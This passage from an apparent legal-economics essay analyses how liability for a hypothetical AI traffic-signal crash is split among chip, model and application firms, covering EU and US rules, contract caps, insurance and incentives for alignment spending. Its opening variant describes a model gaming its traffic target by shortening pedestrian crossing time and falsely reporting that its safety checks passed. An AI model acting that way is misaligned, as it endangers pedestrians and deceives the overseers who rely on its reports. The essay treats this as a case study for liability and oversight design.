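In **Variant 2**, the system shortens pedestrian phases week after week in a way that improves traffic flow, which a random chip error is unlikely to do. If the model does the same on healthy chips in a simulation, investigators can largely rule out the hardware. They should then rerun the simulation with a different traffic target. If the model stops shortening the phases, both the target and the model contributed, and tracing cannot single out one of them as the cause.

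The false report is a further problem because the model wrote part of the evidence. Comparing the report with the signal cabinets' records would expose the contradiction, which is why logs need to come from software the model can't control. Ramakrishnan's doctrine fits this behaviour well, since a person who falsely certified a safety check would be committing a serious wrong and the public clearly expects honest reports. But the bystanders would still need evidence that a true report would have prevented the crash.

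In variant 4, investigators won't find a broken layer. They have to compare the original model with the compressed one on the same traffic, and repeat the runs to separate the effect of compression from ordinary variation. If the original holds traffic back in 98 of 100 recorded dangerous situations and the compressed version does so in only 80, compression is the likely cause. The legal question is then who chose and tested the compressed version.

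The presumptions are strong against the application company here. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the company would probably breach a mandatory safety rule by selling the system without testing the version the city received, and the court would presume a defect. That breach wouldn't prove that the chips or the original model were defective. To hold those suppliers liable, the bystanders would need the records showing who compressed the model and what each firm knew about the result.

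## How the loss is divided among the members

Suppose the crash happened because the model cut the pedestrian phases, the application company set no minimum green time, and a server fault delayed an alarm. A court assigns 10 percent of the fault to the hardware supplier, 50 percent to the model developer and 40 percent to the application company. Their shares of the €12 million are €1.2 million, €6 million and €4.8 million. The amount each firm finally pays also depends on the liability rule, recourse, the firms' contracts and whether each firm has the money.

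### When the application company can't pay

If all three firms can pay, several liability and joint and several liability usually lead to the same final split of the loss. Under several liability, the bystanders may need three successful claims, because they must collect each share from the firm that owes it. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full amount through one successful claim against any of the three.

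Suppose the application company is insolvent and pays nothing. Under several liability, the bystanders receive €7.2 million and bear the remaining €4.8 million. Under joint and several liability, they still receive €12 million, and the two solvent firms cover the shortfall. If the law splits the shortfall in proportion to those firms' fault, the hardware supplier pays another €800,000 and the developer another €4 million, for totals of €2 million and €10 million.

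If the law doesn't divide an unrecoverable share among the remaining firms, whichever firm the bystanders happened to sue bears all of it. A hardware supplier that paid the €12 million and recovered only the developer's own €6 million would bear the other €6 million, five times its own share of €1.2 million.

The usual argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the share of the damages that a defendant cannot pay, and the bystanders did nothing wrong. Critics reply that it encourages lawyers to look for a rich defendant with a trace of fault. The argument for joint and several liability is stronger than usual in a consortium, because the members chose to work with the application company and could have checked its finances. It is weaker against a chipmaker whose chips reached the system through two distributors.

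### Recourse by fault, in equal parts or by contract

Most American states divide the loss among the firms by fault, so a developer that paid the whole €12 million could claim €1.2 million from the hardware supplier and €4.8 million from the application company. Dividing the loss this way is harder under strict liability, because a firm can be liable without having been careless. Courts then tend to compare how much each defect contributed to the harm, so they again face the difficulties of tracing the cause.

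An older rule, still used in Massachusetts, divides the loss equally. Under the state's statute, courts may not consider the firms' relative fault. Each of the three firms would pay €4 million, which is more than three times the hardware supplier's share by fault and €2 million less than the developer's. The rule is crude, but it avoids a second trial over percentages of fault.

French courts have divided the loss equally between the maker of a product and the maker of a component when neither was at fault. Under German law, each firm's share depends mainly on how far it caused the damage, and the others split the share of any firm that is insolvent.

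Firms can also agree to divide the loss differently from the default. If the application company indemnified the others, it would bear the whole €12 million, whatever the percentages. A cap limits what the paying firm can recover from the others.

### Different rules in American states

Joint and several liability was once the general American rule when two or more wrongdoers caused a single injury. Most states have since limited or abolished it. The Third Restatement's volume on apportionment, published in 2000, sets out five alternative rules without recommending one.

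Florida mostly uses several liability. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50 percent, so the model developer, at exactly 50 percent, is liable only for its own share. If the jury had put the developer at 51 percent and the application company at 39, the developer would have been liable for the full €12 million. After recovering €1.2 million from the hardware supplier, it would have borne €10.8 million instead of its own share of about €6.1 million.

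In California, liability is joint and several for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, but each defendant pays only its share of non-economic loss, such as pain. That limit doesn't apply to firms that are strictly liable for the same defective product. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court refused to let a bicycle company shift part of the non-economic damages to the maker of a defective component. Bystanders in California therefore have another reason to prefer a product claim to a negligence claim.

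The table shows the result under each rule when the application company pays nothing. The California row assumes €7 million of economic loss and €5 million of non-economic loss. Where the solvent firms must cover any of the unpaid share, the table assumes that they divide it in proportion to fault, or equally in Massachusetts.

| Rule | Example | Bystanders receive (€ million) | Hardware supplier pays (€ million) | Model developer pays (€ million) |
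|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, recourse by fault | Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that few states adopted | 12.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Joint and several, recourse in equal parts | Massachusetts | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Joint and several for economic loss only | California, in negligence | 10.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Joint and several only above 50 percent | Texas | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Several | Florida | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

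If a court treated the consortium as a joint venture, each member could be liable for the whole loss, even in a state that normally uses several liability.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, a jury divided the loss between the maker of an automated system and its user. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

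In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If that is 33 percent, the whole loss was about $129 million and McGee's share was about $86 million. McGee had settled before the trial, and under Florida's rule Tesla doesn't have to pay any part of McGee's share that the settlement didn't cover.

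The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the full loss, although it was found only one-third responsible. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. A coalition of business groups filed a brief against the verdict on 9 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that they want the court to cancel the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla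 makes a similar argument based on a pre-trial agreement, which the plaintiffs dispute, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. Limiting punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation would cap them at about $128 million and reduce Tesla's total to roughly $170 million.

In the traffic-signal case, the city is in McGee's position. If its engineers had ignored a warning and a Florida jury gave the city 30 percent of the fault, the bystanders couldn't collect that 30 percent from the consortium. A jury would probably give the city a smaller share than McGee's, though, because McGee was supposed to be watching the road, while the city bought a system that sets the lights by itself.

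### Articles 12 to 15 of the EU Directive

EU law would treat the user's share differently. Under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, a firm's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If the Directive had governed the Tesla case and the car had been defective, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee under national law. The city's carelessness, or a hacker's attack on a vulnerable signal system, also wouldn't reduce what the consortium owes the bystanders.

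The injured person's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation. A pedestrian who crossed on red might receive less than one who had a green light.

Article 12 requires joint and several liability when two or more firms are liable under the Directive for the same damage. If the application company is insolvent, the bystanders can collect the full €12 million from any other liable firm. In variant 3, the two suppliers probably have a defence, so the European importer may be the only other liable firm.

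Article 14 of the Directive lets a firm that has compensated the injured person seek recourse from the other firms liable under Article 8. National law sets the method of division and the time limits. Bystanders therefore have fairly uniform rights across the EU, but the amount the developer ultimately pays could differ between France and Germany after identical crashes.

The application company also has no recourse under Article 14 against a supplier with a complete defence, such as the component maker's defence. It would need a contract or another national rule to recover anything from that supplier.

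Under Article 12, a software supplier can ask the manufacturer that integrates its software to give up recourse, but only if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when the software went on the market. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting companies with close ownership links. A 30-person developer controlled by a large technology company would usually not qualify. An independent developer that qualifies when its software goes on the market keeps the protection for that software even if it later grows to 5,000 people.

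According to the recitals, the waiver is meant to support innovation, and the product's manufacturer is liable for its components anyway. The bystanders can still sue the small supplier, because the waiver binds only the two firms. If the manufacturer is insolvent, the small supplier may have to pay the full €12 million despite the waiver.

The Directive leaves open whether a large developer can obtain the same waiver. National contract law seems to decide this, since Article 15 bans only limits that apply "in relation to the injured person". German courts, for example, sometimes strike down liability caps in standard terms even when both parties are businesses. One could also argue that a special rule for small firms implies that others can't have the waiver, but this reading seems weaker.

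Article 15 also prevents countries from capping liability. The 1985 rules allowed caps, and Germany limited compensation for personal injuries from the same defect to €85 million. A €12 million crash is far below that limit, but compensation for injuries caused by a flaw in a model that controls lights in fifty cities might reach it.

If all the liable firms are insolvent, Article 8 allows but does not require a country to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money.

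### Caps and indemnities in suppliers' terms

Article 15 does not stop the members from shifting the loss among themselves, and suppliers' published terms shift much of it towards the application company. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so the published terms do not always apply.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each party's liability to the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic provides its services "as is", and the customer has to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose. The terms also exclude consequential and indirect damages. A developer might argue that money paid to injured third parties is a loss of this kind. If that argument succeeded, the application company would recover nothing.

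Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against claims that the services or their output infringe intellectual property, and generally not where the claim arises from combining them with another company's technology. Customers indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their "Inputs or other data". A traffic target is an input, so this could cover a bystander's claim against the developer. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own violation of law or breach of the agreement, and lawyers could argue over whether selling a defective product is such a violation. The cap on damages doesn't apply to indemnities.

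OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement was more direct. It required customers to indemnify the company against claims related to "Customer Applications", which would include a traffic-signal system built on its model. The agreement generally limited OpenAI's own liability to twelve months' payments, but did not apply that limit to the customer's indemnity. The version that replaced it, dated 1 January 2026, also exempts indemnities from a liability limit, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms.

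OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated in November, still limit the indemnity for output from its programming interface to intellectual property claims. The terms also make users "responsible for actions" that the company's agents take.

Hardware suppliers use similar clauses. The May 2026 software licence from NVIDIA (2026), the largest maker of AI chips, describes the software as "not tested or certified by NVIDIA for use in any Critical Application". Customers are solely responsible for adding enough safety features and backups, and must defend NVIDIA against claims over products that use the software. NVIDIA's liability has a twelve-month cap, or a $100 cap for free software. Unlike in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the cap generally also applies to the customer's indemnity, but a customer that breaches the licence's restrictions can lose that protection.

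NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* (2025) limit its liability for hardware from its online store to the price paid. For European buyers, the terms make an exception where product liability law forbids such a limit. The store doesn't sell for resale, so a consortium would probably buy its servers under a different contract.

### Why the application company keeps the loss

Suppose the application company paid the developer €300,000 and the hardware supplier €400,000 in the year before the crash, and each contract caps liability at the amount paid under it that year. The application company then compensates the bystanders in full. Without the caps, it would recover €7.2 million and bear €4.8 million. With them, it recovers at most €700,000 and bears at least €11.3 million, which is 94 percent of the loss, although it was only 40 percent at fault.

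The result is even harsher in variant 1, where the hardware supplier was responsible for the faulty chip. If the bystanders collect from the application company, it could recover only €400,000 of the €12 million, despite having done little or nothing wrong.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for the caps. A developer that earns €300,000 from a customer can't easily accept a €12 million risk, especially if it doesn't know whether its model will write advertisements or control a junction. The application company knows how the model will be used, so it is better able to include the risk in its price and buy insurance. The argument is weaker in a consortium, where the developer helped assemble a package for cities and knows quite well what its model will do.

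The division of the loss also depends on bargaining power. A small application company usually accepts the developer's standard terms, while a city can demand its own terms from the application company. The company may therefore promise the city full compensation but be able to recover only a year's fees from its suppliers. A large company that leads an export consortium should be able to negotiate better terms.

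The application company may also have to seek recourse in several forums. For customers in the European Economic Area, disputes under Anthropic's terms go to an arbitrator in Dublin, while disputes under NVIDIA's software licence go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. If the arbitrator decided that the chip caused the crash and the court decided that the model did, the application company would recover nothing from either supplier. A consortium can avoid this with one agreement that sets each member's share of the loss in advance and sends every dispute among members to the same tribunal.

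These clauses do not bind the bystanders, so the contracts protect a liable supplier only up to the amount that the application company's money and insurance can cover.

### Insurance exclusions and dedicated AI cover

American businesses usually insure against injuries to outsiders through a commercial general liability policy. Many of these policies don't mention AI, which leaves room to argue that they cover it. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions from Verisk, the company that drafts many of the industry's forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms from generative AI. A narrower one leaves bodily injury covered and excludes only harms such as defamation. Another is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work.

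These exclusions are optional, so two application companies with the same product may have very different cover. It is also unclear how they would apply to a traffic-signal agent. Verisk's definition covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses. A general-purpose model fits that definition, but the insured company could argue that signal timings aren't content. In variant 1, the company could also argue that the injury arose from a faulty chip and would have happened with ordinary software.

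W. R. Berkley drafted a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Those policies mostly cover financial loss, so they matter less to injured pedestrians. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Insurers have good reason to be nervous. They rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but one flaw in a popular model could cause crashes in many cities in the same week.

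Specialist insurers now sell the AI cover that others are removing. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might pay, for example, if a tool's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent.

This kind of cover suits variant 4 fairly well, because the effect of compression on the model's behaviour can be measured. It suits variant 2 less well, because the model met its traffic target and reported that its checks had passed, so by the obvious measures it was performing as expected. A consortium that buys such a policy should make sure that it measures pedestrian safety and that the measurements don't come from the model itself.

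Insurance doesn't remove the caps either. An insurer that pays for the application company normally takes over its recourse claim, which is still limited to €300,000 against the developer. The bystanders' own health insurers are not bound by this limit. If they have taken over an injured person's rights, Article 5 of the Directive lets them claim compensation in that person's place, and the developer can't use its contract with the application company against them.

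## How each division of liability affects spending on alignment

A model developer whose contract caps its liability at €300,000 has little financial reason to spend €500,000 a year to prevent a €12 million crash. Making the developer liable for the whole loss would change that, but the application company and the hardware supplier would have less reason to do their own safety work. Economists have studied how to divide a loss among several firms so that each takes the precautions that are worth their cost, and most of their results carry over to a consortium.

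The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* divides that total into the cost of injuries and of avoiding them, the cost of spreading risk, and the cost of administering the law. Calabresi proposed replacing fault with simpler strict liability rules aimed at the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. This party is hard to identify in a bundled AI system because the hardware supplier, the model developer and the application company can each prevent part of the risk.

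### The share each firm needs

Suppose the traffic-signal system has a 20 percent chance each year of a crash that costs €12 million. Each firm can buy one measure that lowers this chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the reductions can be added together, that there is at most one crash a year, and that each firm considers only its average yearly cost.

| Firm | Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance of a crash | Fall in expected loss | Share of liability needed |
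|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Alignment work | €0.5m | 10 points | €1.2m | 42% |
| Application company | Safeguard on the signals | €0.3m | 5 points | €0.6m | 50% |
| Hardware supplier | Chip testing | €0.1m | 2 points | €0.24m | 42% |

A firm buys an alignment measure if its share of the liability, multiplied by the fall in expected loss, is at least the cost of the measure. The developer's measure costs 0.5 and lowers expected loss by 1.2, so the developer buys it only if it bears at least 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percent, of the liability.

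All three measures are worth buying, because together they cost €0.9 million a year and cut the chance of a crash to 3 percent, which lowers the expected loss from €2.4 million to €0.36 million. But the minimum shares of liability the firms would need to bear to have a reason to act add up to about 133 percent, so no fixed split gives all three that reason.

The best fixed split gives the developer 42 percent of the liability, the application company 50 percent and the hardware supplier 8 percent. Under this split, the firms would pay for the alignment work and the safeguard but not the chip testing. Equal thirds are the worst choice here. Each firm would owe €4 million after a crash, but none would pay for any of the measures, because a third of each measure's benefit is less than its cost.

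If an indemnity puts all liability on the application company, only the safeguard gets funded. The contract caps in the last section have much the same effect. With a €300,000 cap, the developer gains only €30,000 a year from alignment work that costs €500,000. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that any party without exposure to liability will underinvest. A firm can also underinvest when it has quite a lot of exposure, as it does under the equal split.

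Calabresi's cheapest-cost-avoider test doesn't solve the problem either. The developer and the hardware supplier each pay €50,000 for every percentage point of risk they remove, and the application company pays €60,000. The developer can remove the most risk, so a court would probably hold it liable. But if the developer bore the whole loss, the consortium would lose the application company's safeguard and the supplier's chip testing, which together save €0.44 million a year more than they cost. The test works best when one party's precaution makes the others' unnecessary.

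### Why a team can't simply share the loss

The same difficulty appears in ordinary teamwork. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) studies people who produce something together and divide the proceeds. A member who works harder puts in all of the extra effort but keeps only part of what it earns, so everybody works too little.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. If members can adjust their effort gradually, the team does best when each member adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the whole team gains from it. A member who receives 30 percent of the gain stops much earlier. Each member would need 100 percent of the extra gain to choose the best level of effort, so three members would need 300 percent in total. The traffic example needs only 133 percent because each firm either buys its whole measure or does nothing.

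More complicated pay formulas don't help, even ones with sudden jumps, as long as the members divide exactly what the team produces. Nobody can tell from a poor result who slacked off, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each person, and the total cut has to exceed the fall in output. A consortium has the same problem after an unexplained crash, when nobody can tell which member was at fault.

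Border shows that the team can solve this by "breaking the budget", which means agreeing to give up money when results are poor. In the traffic example, the developer would owe €5 million after a crash, the application company €6 million and the hardware supplier €5 million, for a total of €16 million. The bystanders would receive €12 million, and the other €4 million would have to go outside the consortium, perhaps to a public fund. Fines under the AI Act and American punitive damages take more from firms than the victims lost, though nobody sets them by this calculation.

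One practical objection is that a consortium facing €16 million in liability for a €12 million crash has more reason to conceal what happened. Another is that the method assumes firms care only about average outcomes. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that it doesn't generally work when members dislike risk, as the owners of a small application company probably do. Rasmusen's alternative is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result. It works in more situations than other contracts that keep the money inside the team, but a court or a consortium seems very unlikely to adopt it.

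### Recourse based on fault

Fixed shares of liability fail partly because a firm pays the same amount after a crash whether or not it was careful. Recourse based on fault removes this problem, because if only one firm was careless, that firm bears the whole loss.

Each firm buys its measure if the other two have bought theirs. If the developer skips the alignment work, the chance of a crash is 13 percent and its expected liability is €1.56 million, so it spends €0.5 million on the work. The application company buys the €0.3 million safeguard because its expected liability would otherwise be €0.96 million. The hardware supplier spends €0.1 million on testing because its expected liability would otherwise be €0.6 million.

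All three firms might instead be careless and expect to split the bill. Their expected liability would then total €2.4 million, while all three measures together cost €0.9 million. No matter how a court divided the €2.4 million, at least one firm would pay more than its own measure costs, so that firm would do better to take care. The same reasoning applies when any two firms are careless. If only one is careless, it faces the whole loss, so it takes care too.

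Under negligence, if courts know what each party did and set the standard of care at the right level, the division of damages among careless parties makes no difference. Even a rule that leaves all the damages with whichever party the victim happens to sue would work, because nobody chooses to be careless. Landes and Posner (1980) reached this result in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, and Golding (1982) gives a version of the proof in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*.

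When only one firm is careless, though, its spending on alignment depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) uses the example of two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. Under negligence with joint and several liability, both dump the right amount. If each pays only in proportion to the waste it dumped, the victim bears part of the extra harm caused by a careless firm, because the careful firm owes nothing. In the traffic case, a court might attribute only 30 percent of a crash to a careless developer and let the bystanders bear the rest. The developer's expected liability would fall to €468,000, slightly less than the cost of the alignment work, so it would stop paying for that work.

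| Division of the loss | Measures the firms buy | Chance of a crash | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | None | 20% | €2.40m |
| All on the application company | Safeguard | 15% | €2.10m |
| All on the developer | Alignment work | 10% | €1.70m |
| 42% developer, 50% application company, 8% hardware supplier | Alignment work and safeguard | 5% | €1.40m |
| Whole loss on the careless firm | All three | 3% | €1.26m |

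*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) identified a different weakness in negligence. A firm that takes due care pays no damages, so it has no reason to consider whether it should carry on the activity at all. After all three measures, the system still causes an expected €0.36 million of harm a year. If it produces only €0.2 million a year of value in a small town, after all other costs, the consortium should not sell it there. Under negligence it would, because bystanders bear the remaining harm.

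A combination of rules can deal with both problems. The firms can be strictly liable to bystanders, as under the EU Directive, and then settle among themselves by fault. They would have to share the €0.36 million somehow, but each would still pay less by being careful. Even a hardware supplier that bore the full amount would pay €0.46 million including its testing, compared with €0.6 million if it were the only careless firm. But recourse under the Directive depends on national law, so not every country will have this combination.

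Variant 4 remains a problem. Suppose testing the compressed model on the actual chips costs €150,000 a year and cuts the remaining risk by 2 points, a reduction worth €240,000. Fault-based recourse gives no one a reason to pay for that test unless a law or contract already makes someone responsible for it. The AI Act does this by requiring the provider to test the system, once the Act's high-risk duties apply.

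### Contracts between firms that can see each other's work

The legal split matters less if the firms can make enforceable bargains. Suppose an indemnity puts the whole loss on the application company. The alignment work would save that company €1.2 million a year, so it could pay the developer €0.8 million to do it and both would gain. It could also pay the hardware supplier €150,000 for chip testing that saves it €240,000. The consortium would then buy all three measures, even though the law or the contract puts the loss on one member.

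This works only if the application company can check what it pays for. It can ask for chip test records and repeat some of the tests, but it has no equally reliable check on alignment work. Instead, it could make the developer promise to pay €5 million after any crash, which is just enough to make alignment work worthwhile for the developer. It would need another €5 million promise from the hardware supplier to get the chips tested. The application company would then bear only €2 million of the loss itself and would no longer buy the safeguard, so the team problem returns.

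*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms decide how much safety training to add. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety training because a safer model is worth more to the firms and earns higher fees.

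But the provider keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. In the traffic example, suppose the developer has to spend €0.5 million on alignment before negotiating. If it then captures 40 percent of the €1.2 million that the alignment is worth, it receives €0.48 million, less than it spent. Tsoy found that the customers, by contrast, compete with each other and generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit.

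Tsoy also considered making the provider liable. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the provider, safety spending stays the same and the provider just raises its fees to cover the liability it has taken on. Adding new liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by shrinking everybody's profits. Safety spending rises on balance if training can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers.

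This result rests on some strong assumptions, though if it held generally, much of the argument over which firm should pay would be pointless. The analysis assumes that customers know how much safety training the provider did and, in the version where the provider is liable, that they negotiate over their own safety work as well as the fee. It leaves out catastrophic risk and focuses on errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become rarer with more training data. Customers can observe a good deal about these errors but know much less about whether a model will game a target or hide a failed check, so legal liability probably matters more for those failures.

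### One model in ten bundles

A developer rarely trains a general-purpose model for a single city. Suppose the same alignment work makes the model safer in ten bundles like this one. The work still costs €0.5 million a year but now saves €12 million, so the share of liability the developer must bear in each bundle for the work to cover its cost falls from 42 percent to about 4 percent.

The three shares now add up to 96 percent, so a fixed split can secure every measure. This is a good reason to keep considering fixed shares, which are much simpler to apply than fault. It also weakens the case for putting most of the liability on a large developer, since a modest share may be enough.

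A very low liability cap can still remove the developer's financial incentive to do alignment work. If each of ten contracts has a €300,000 cap, the developer gains €300,000 a year from the work, which is less than it costs. The developer would need seventeen such customers to cover the cost.

Tsoy's results are similar. The provider's return on safety spending grows with the number of customers, and with enough of them it may invest so much that customers stop doing their own safety training. Total safety spending doesn't fall, but customers may be neglecting precautions that only they can take. In Tsoy's analysis, total safety investment is generally lower with open-weight models, because a provider's ongoing work no longer benefits all users at once.

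The estimate of 4 percent assumes that the work helps equally in every product. Training a model to report its checks honestly probably helps in most products, but training it to leave pedestrians enough time to cross helps only at junctions, so the developer's other customers don't help pay for it. Tsoy allows for this by treating the provider's general safety data as less effective than data a customer collects for its own task.

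### Firms with too little money to pay

All these calculations assume that a firm can pay what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with only $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

A developer with only €3 million in assets therefore gains 10 percent of that, or €0.3 million, from the alignment work, even if the law makes it liable for the whole crash. The work costs €0.5 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. It would need €5 million in assets for strict liability to give it enough reason to.

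Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because careful firms escape liability altogether. If the developer is the only careless firm in the traffic case, taking care would eliminate its 13 percent chance of losing its assets, rather than reduce that chance by 10 percentage points. It would therefore take care if it had at least about €3.9 million in assets, so a developer with €4 million would do so but one with €3 million would not.

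The developer's spending on alignment also depends on how many customers it has. Suppose the €3 million developer bears the liability in ten cities and crashes happen independently. If the other firms take care, alignment work cuts the yearly chance of at least one crash from about 75 percent to about 26 percent. That reduction is worth nearly €1.5 million to the developer, so it pays for the work. But if one flaw would cause crashes in all ten cities at once, the gain falls back to €0.3 million. The most dangerous failures in a widely used model are likely to be of this kind.

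Joint and several liability can help by making a richer firm cover the €9 million the developer can't pay. As in a joint venture, the richer firm then has a reason to make sure the developer does the alignment work, because that work would save the richer firm €0.9 million a year. Shavell makes the same argument for extending liability to parties that have assets and can control the firm causing the risk.

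Joint and several liability can also weaken a firm's incentive to reduce harm. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. For example, holding traffic to a lower speed might reduce the damage in a crash from €12 million to €8 million. A developer with €6 million shares the liability equally with an application company that has no money. Under several liability, the lower speed cuts what the developer pays from €6 million to €4 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the full damages because the application company can't pay. It loses all €6 million either way, so the lower speed saves it nothing. If the developer were much richer, joint and several liability would give it the stronger incentive, so neither rule is always better when firms have limited money.

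Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since firms like this tend not to buy enough cover voluntarily. Three quarters of the developer's premium for full cover would pay for the €9 million it would never have paid itself. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that whether compulsory insurance improves safety depends on what the insurer can see. An insurer that can verify alignment work could charge €0.36 million a year with it and €1.56 million without it, and the developer would do the work to save €1.2 million. An insurer that can't verify the work has to charge the same either way, and the fully insured developer would then have even less reason to take care than when it risked losing its own €3 million.

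Shavell's other possible remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. Allowing only developers with at least €12 million in assets to supply traffic systems would solve this problem, but it would exclude a small developer that could easily cover its expected loss of a few hundred thousand euros a year.

### Joint liability for developers and deployers

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "liability matrix" for dividing responsibility between the developer of an AI system and its deployer. The matrix sorts cases by how frequently the system is deployed and by whether the potential harm has endogenous causes, such as people deliberately feeding the system misleading data, or exogenous ones, such as changes in the world that leave its training out of date. It does not calculate each party's share of the liability.

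Kretschmer and colleagues favour joint liability for AI in continuous use, such as an agent that controls traffic signals. A new school might change who crosses the road, or delivery drivers might learn that creeping over a sensor gets them a green light. The city and the application company would notice first, but the developer may be the only firm that can retrain the model. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that retraining can benefit society by more than it costs and still not be worthwhile for any single firm.

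Joint liability gives the hardware supplier, model developer and application company each a stake in fixing the problem, but the traffic example suggests it isn't enough alone. If the three firms ended up splitting the damages equally in that case, none would pay for its own preventive measure. Joint liability works better when the firms that paid can recover damages from whichever firm ignored the warning, or when a contract assigns the retraining and its cost in advance.

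*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives a different reason to hold careless companies and users jointly and severally liable. In its experiment, mock jurors shifted blame from the company behind a generative AI system to the person using it, who usually has less money, so the victim may recover less. The paper also favors this rule because it would strengthen companies' incentive to invest in alignment. It suggests that jurors wouldn't invent fault against an innocent company just to get the victim paid.

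A small shift in blame could remove a developer's incentive to pay for alignment work. If a jury moved ten points of fault from a developer with 50 percent to the city, the developer's share would fall to 40 percent, just below the level at which the work is worth buying. Joint and several liability wouldn't restore the incentive in that case, because a city can normally pay and the developer could recover those ten points from it. It would work much better where the careless user is a private person with no money.

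### Whether courts can judge alignment work

Recourse by fault gave the best result in the example, but it requires a court to determine which firm was careless. A court can do this for the safeguard, because an engineer can check whether the system had a minimum green time, and for the chip, because testing leaves fairly clear records. Carelessness in alignment is much harder to judge, partly because a developer may do a lot of work that turns out not to help.

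Golding finds that a court that measures care imperfectly can usually still get firms to take the right level of care by adjusting the standard, if its errors aren't too large and the firms know no more than it does. When the firms know more, as a developer nearly always will about how it trained its model, the result depends on how careless parties share the loss. Rules that let one careless party recover from another can then do better than rules that don't.

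A court might set the wrong standard. If it expects only a €100,000 evaluation that cuts the risk by 2 points, the developer has no reason under negligence to do the full €500,000 of work. If it expects too much, the developer may waste money, because it would spend up to €1.56 million to avoid being the only careless firm, although the alignment work is worth only €1.2 million.

One way round this is a rule that doesn't require courts to decide whether the alignment training was good enough. The developer bears the whole loss unless another firm failed to do something specific and easy to check, such as installing the safeguard or testing the chips, in which case that firm bears it. The application company and the hardware supplier then have the same strong reason to take care as before. Because the developer can expect them to do so, it expects to bear the remaining losses itself, and spending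 €0.5 million on alignment would reduce those losses by €1.2 million. All three firms therefore pay for their precautions.

This arrangement needs a developer with enough money, and it makes that developer pay for crashes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The developer might respond by raising its price or refusing to supply traffic systems, which would be right only if the risk exceeded the benefit. The arrangement also depends on a complete list of what the other firms must do, and the untested combination in variant 4 could easily be missing from that list.

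### Paperwork and hidden test results

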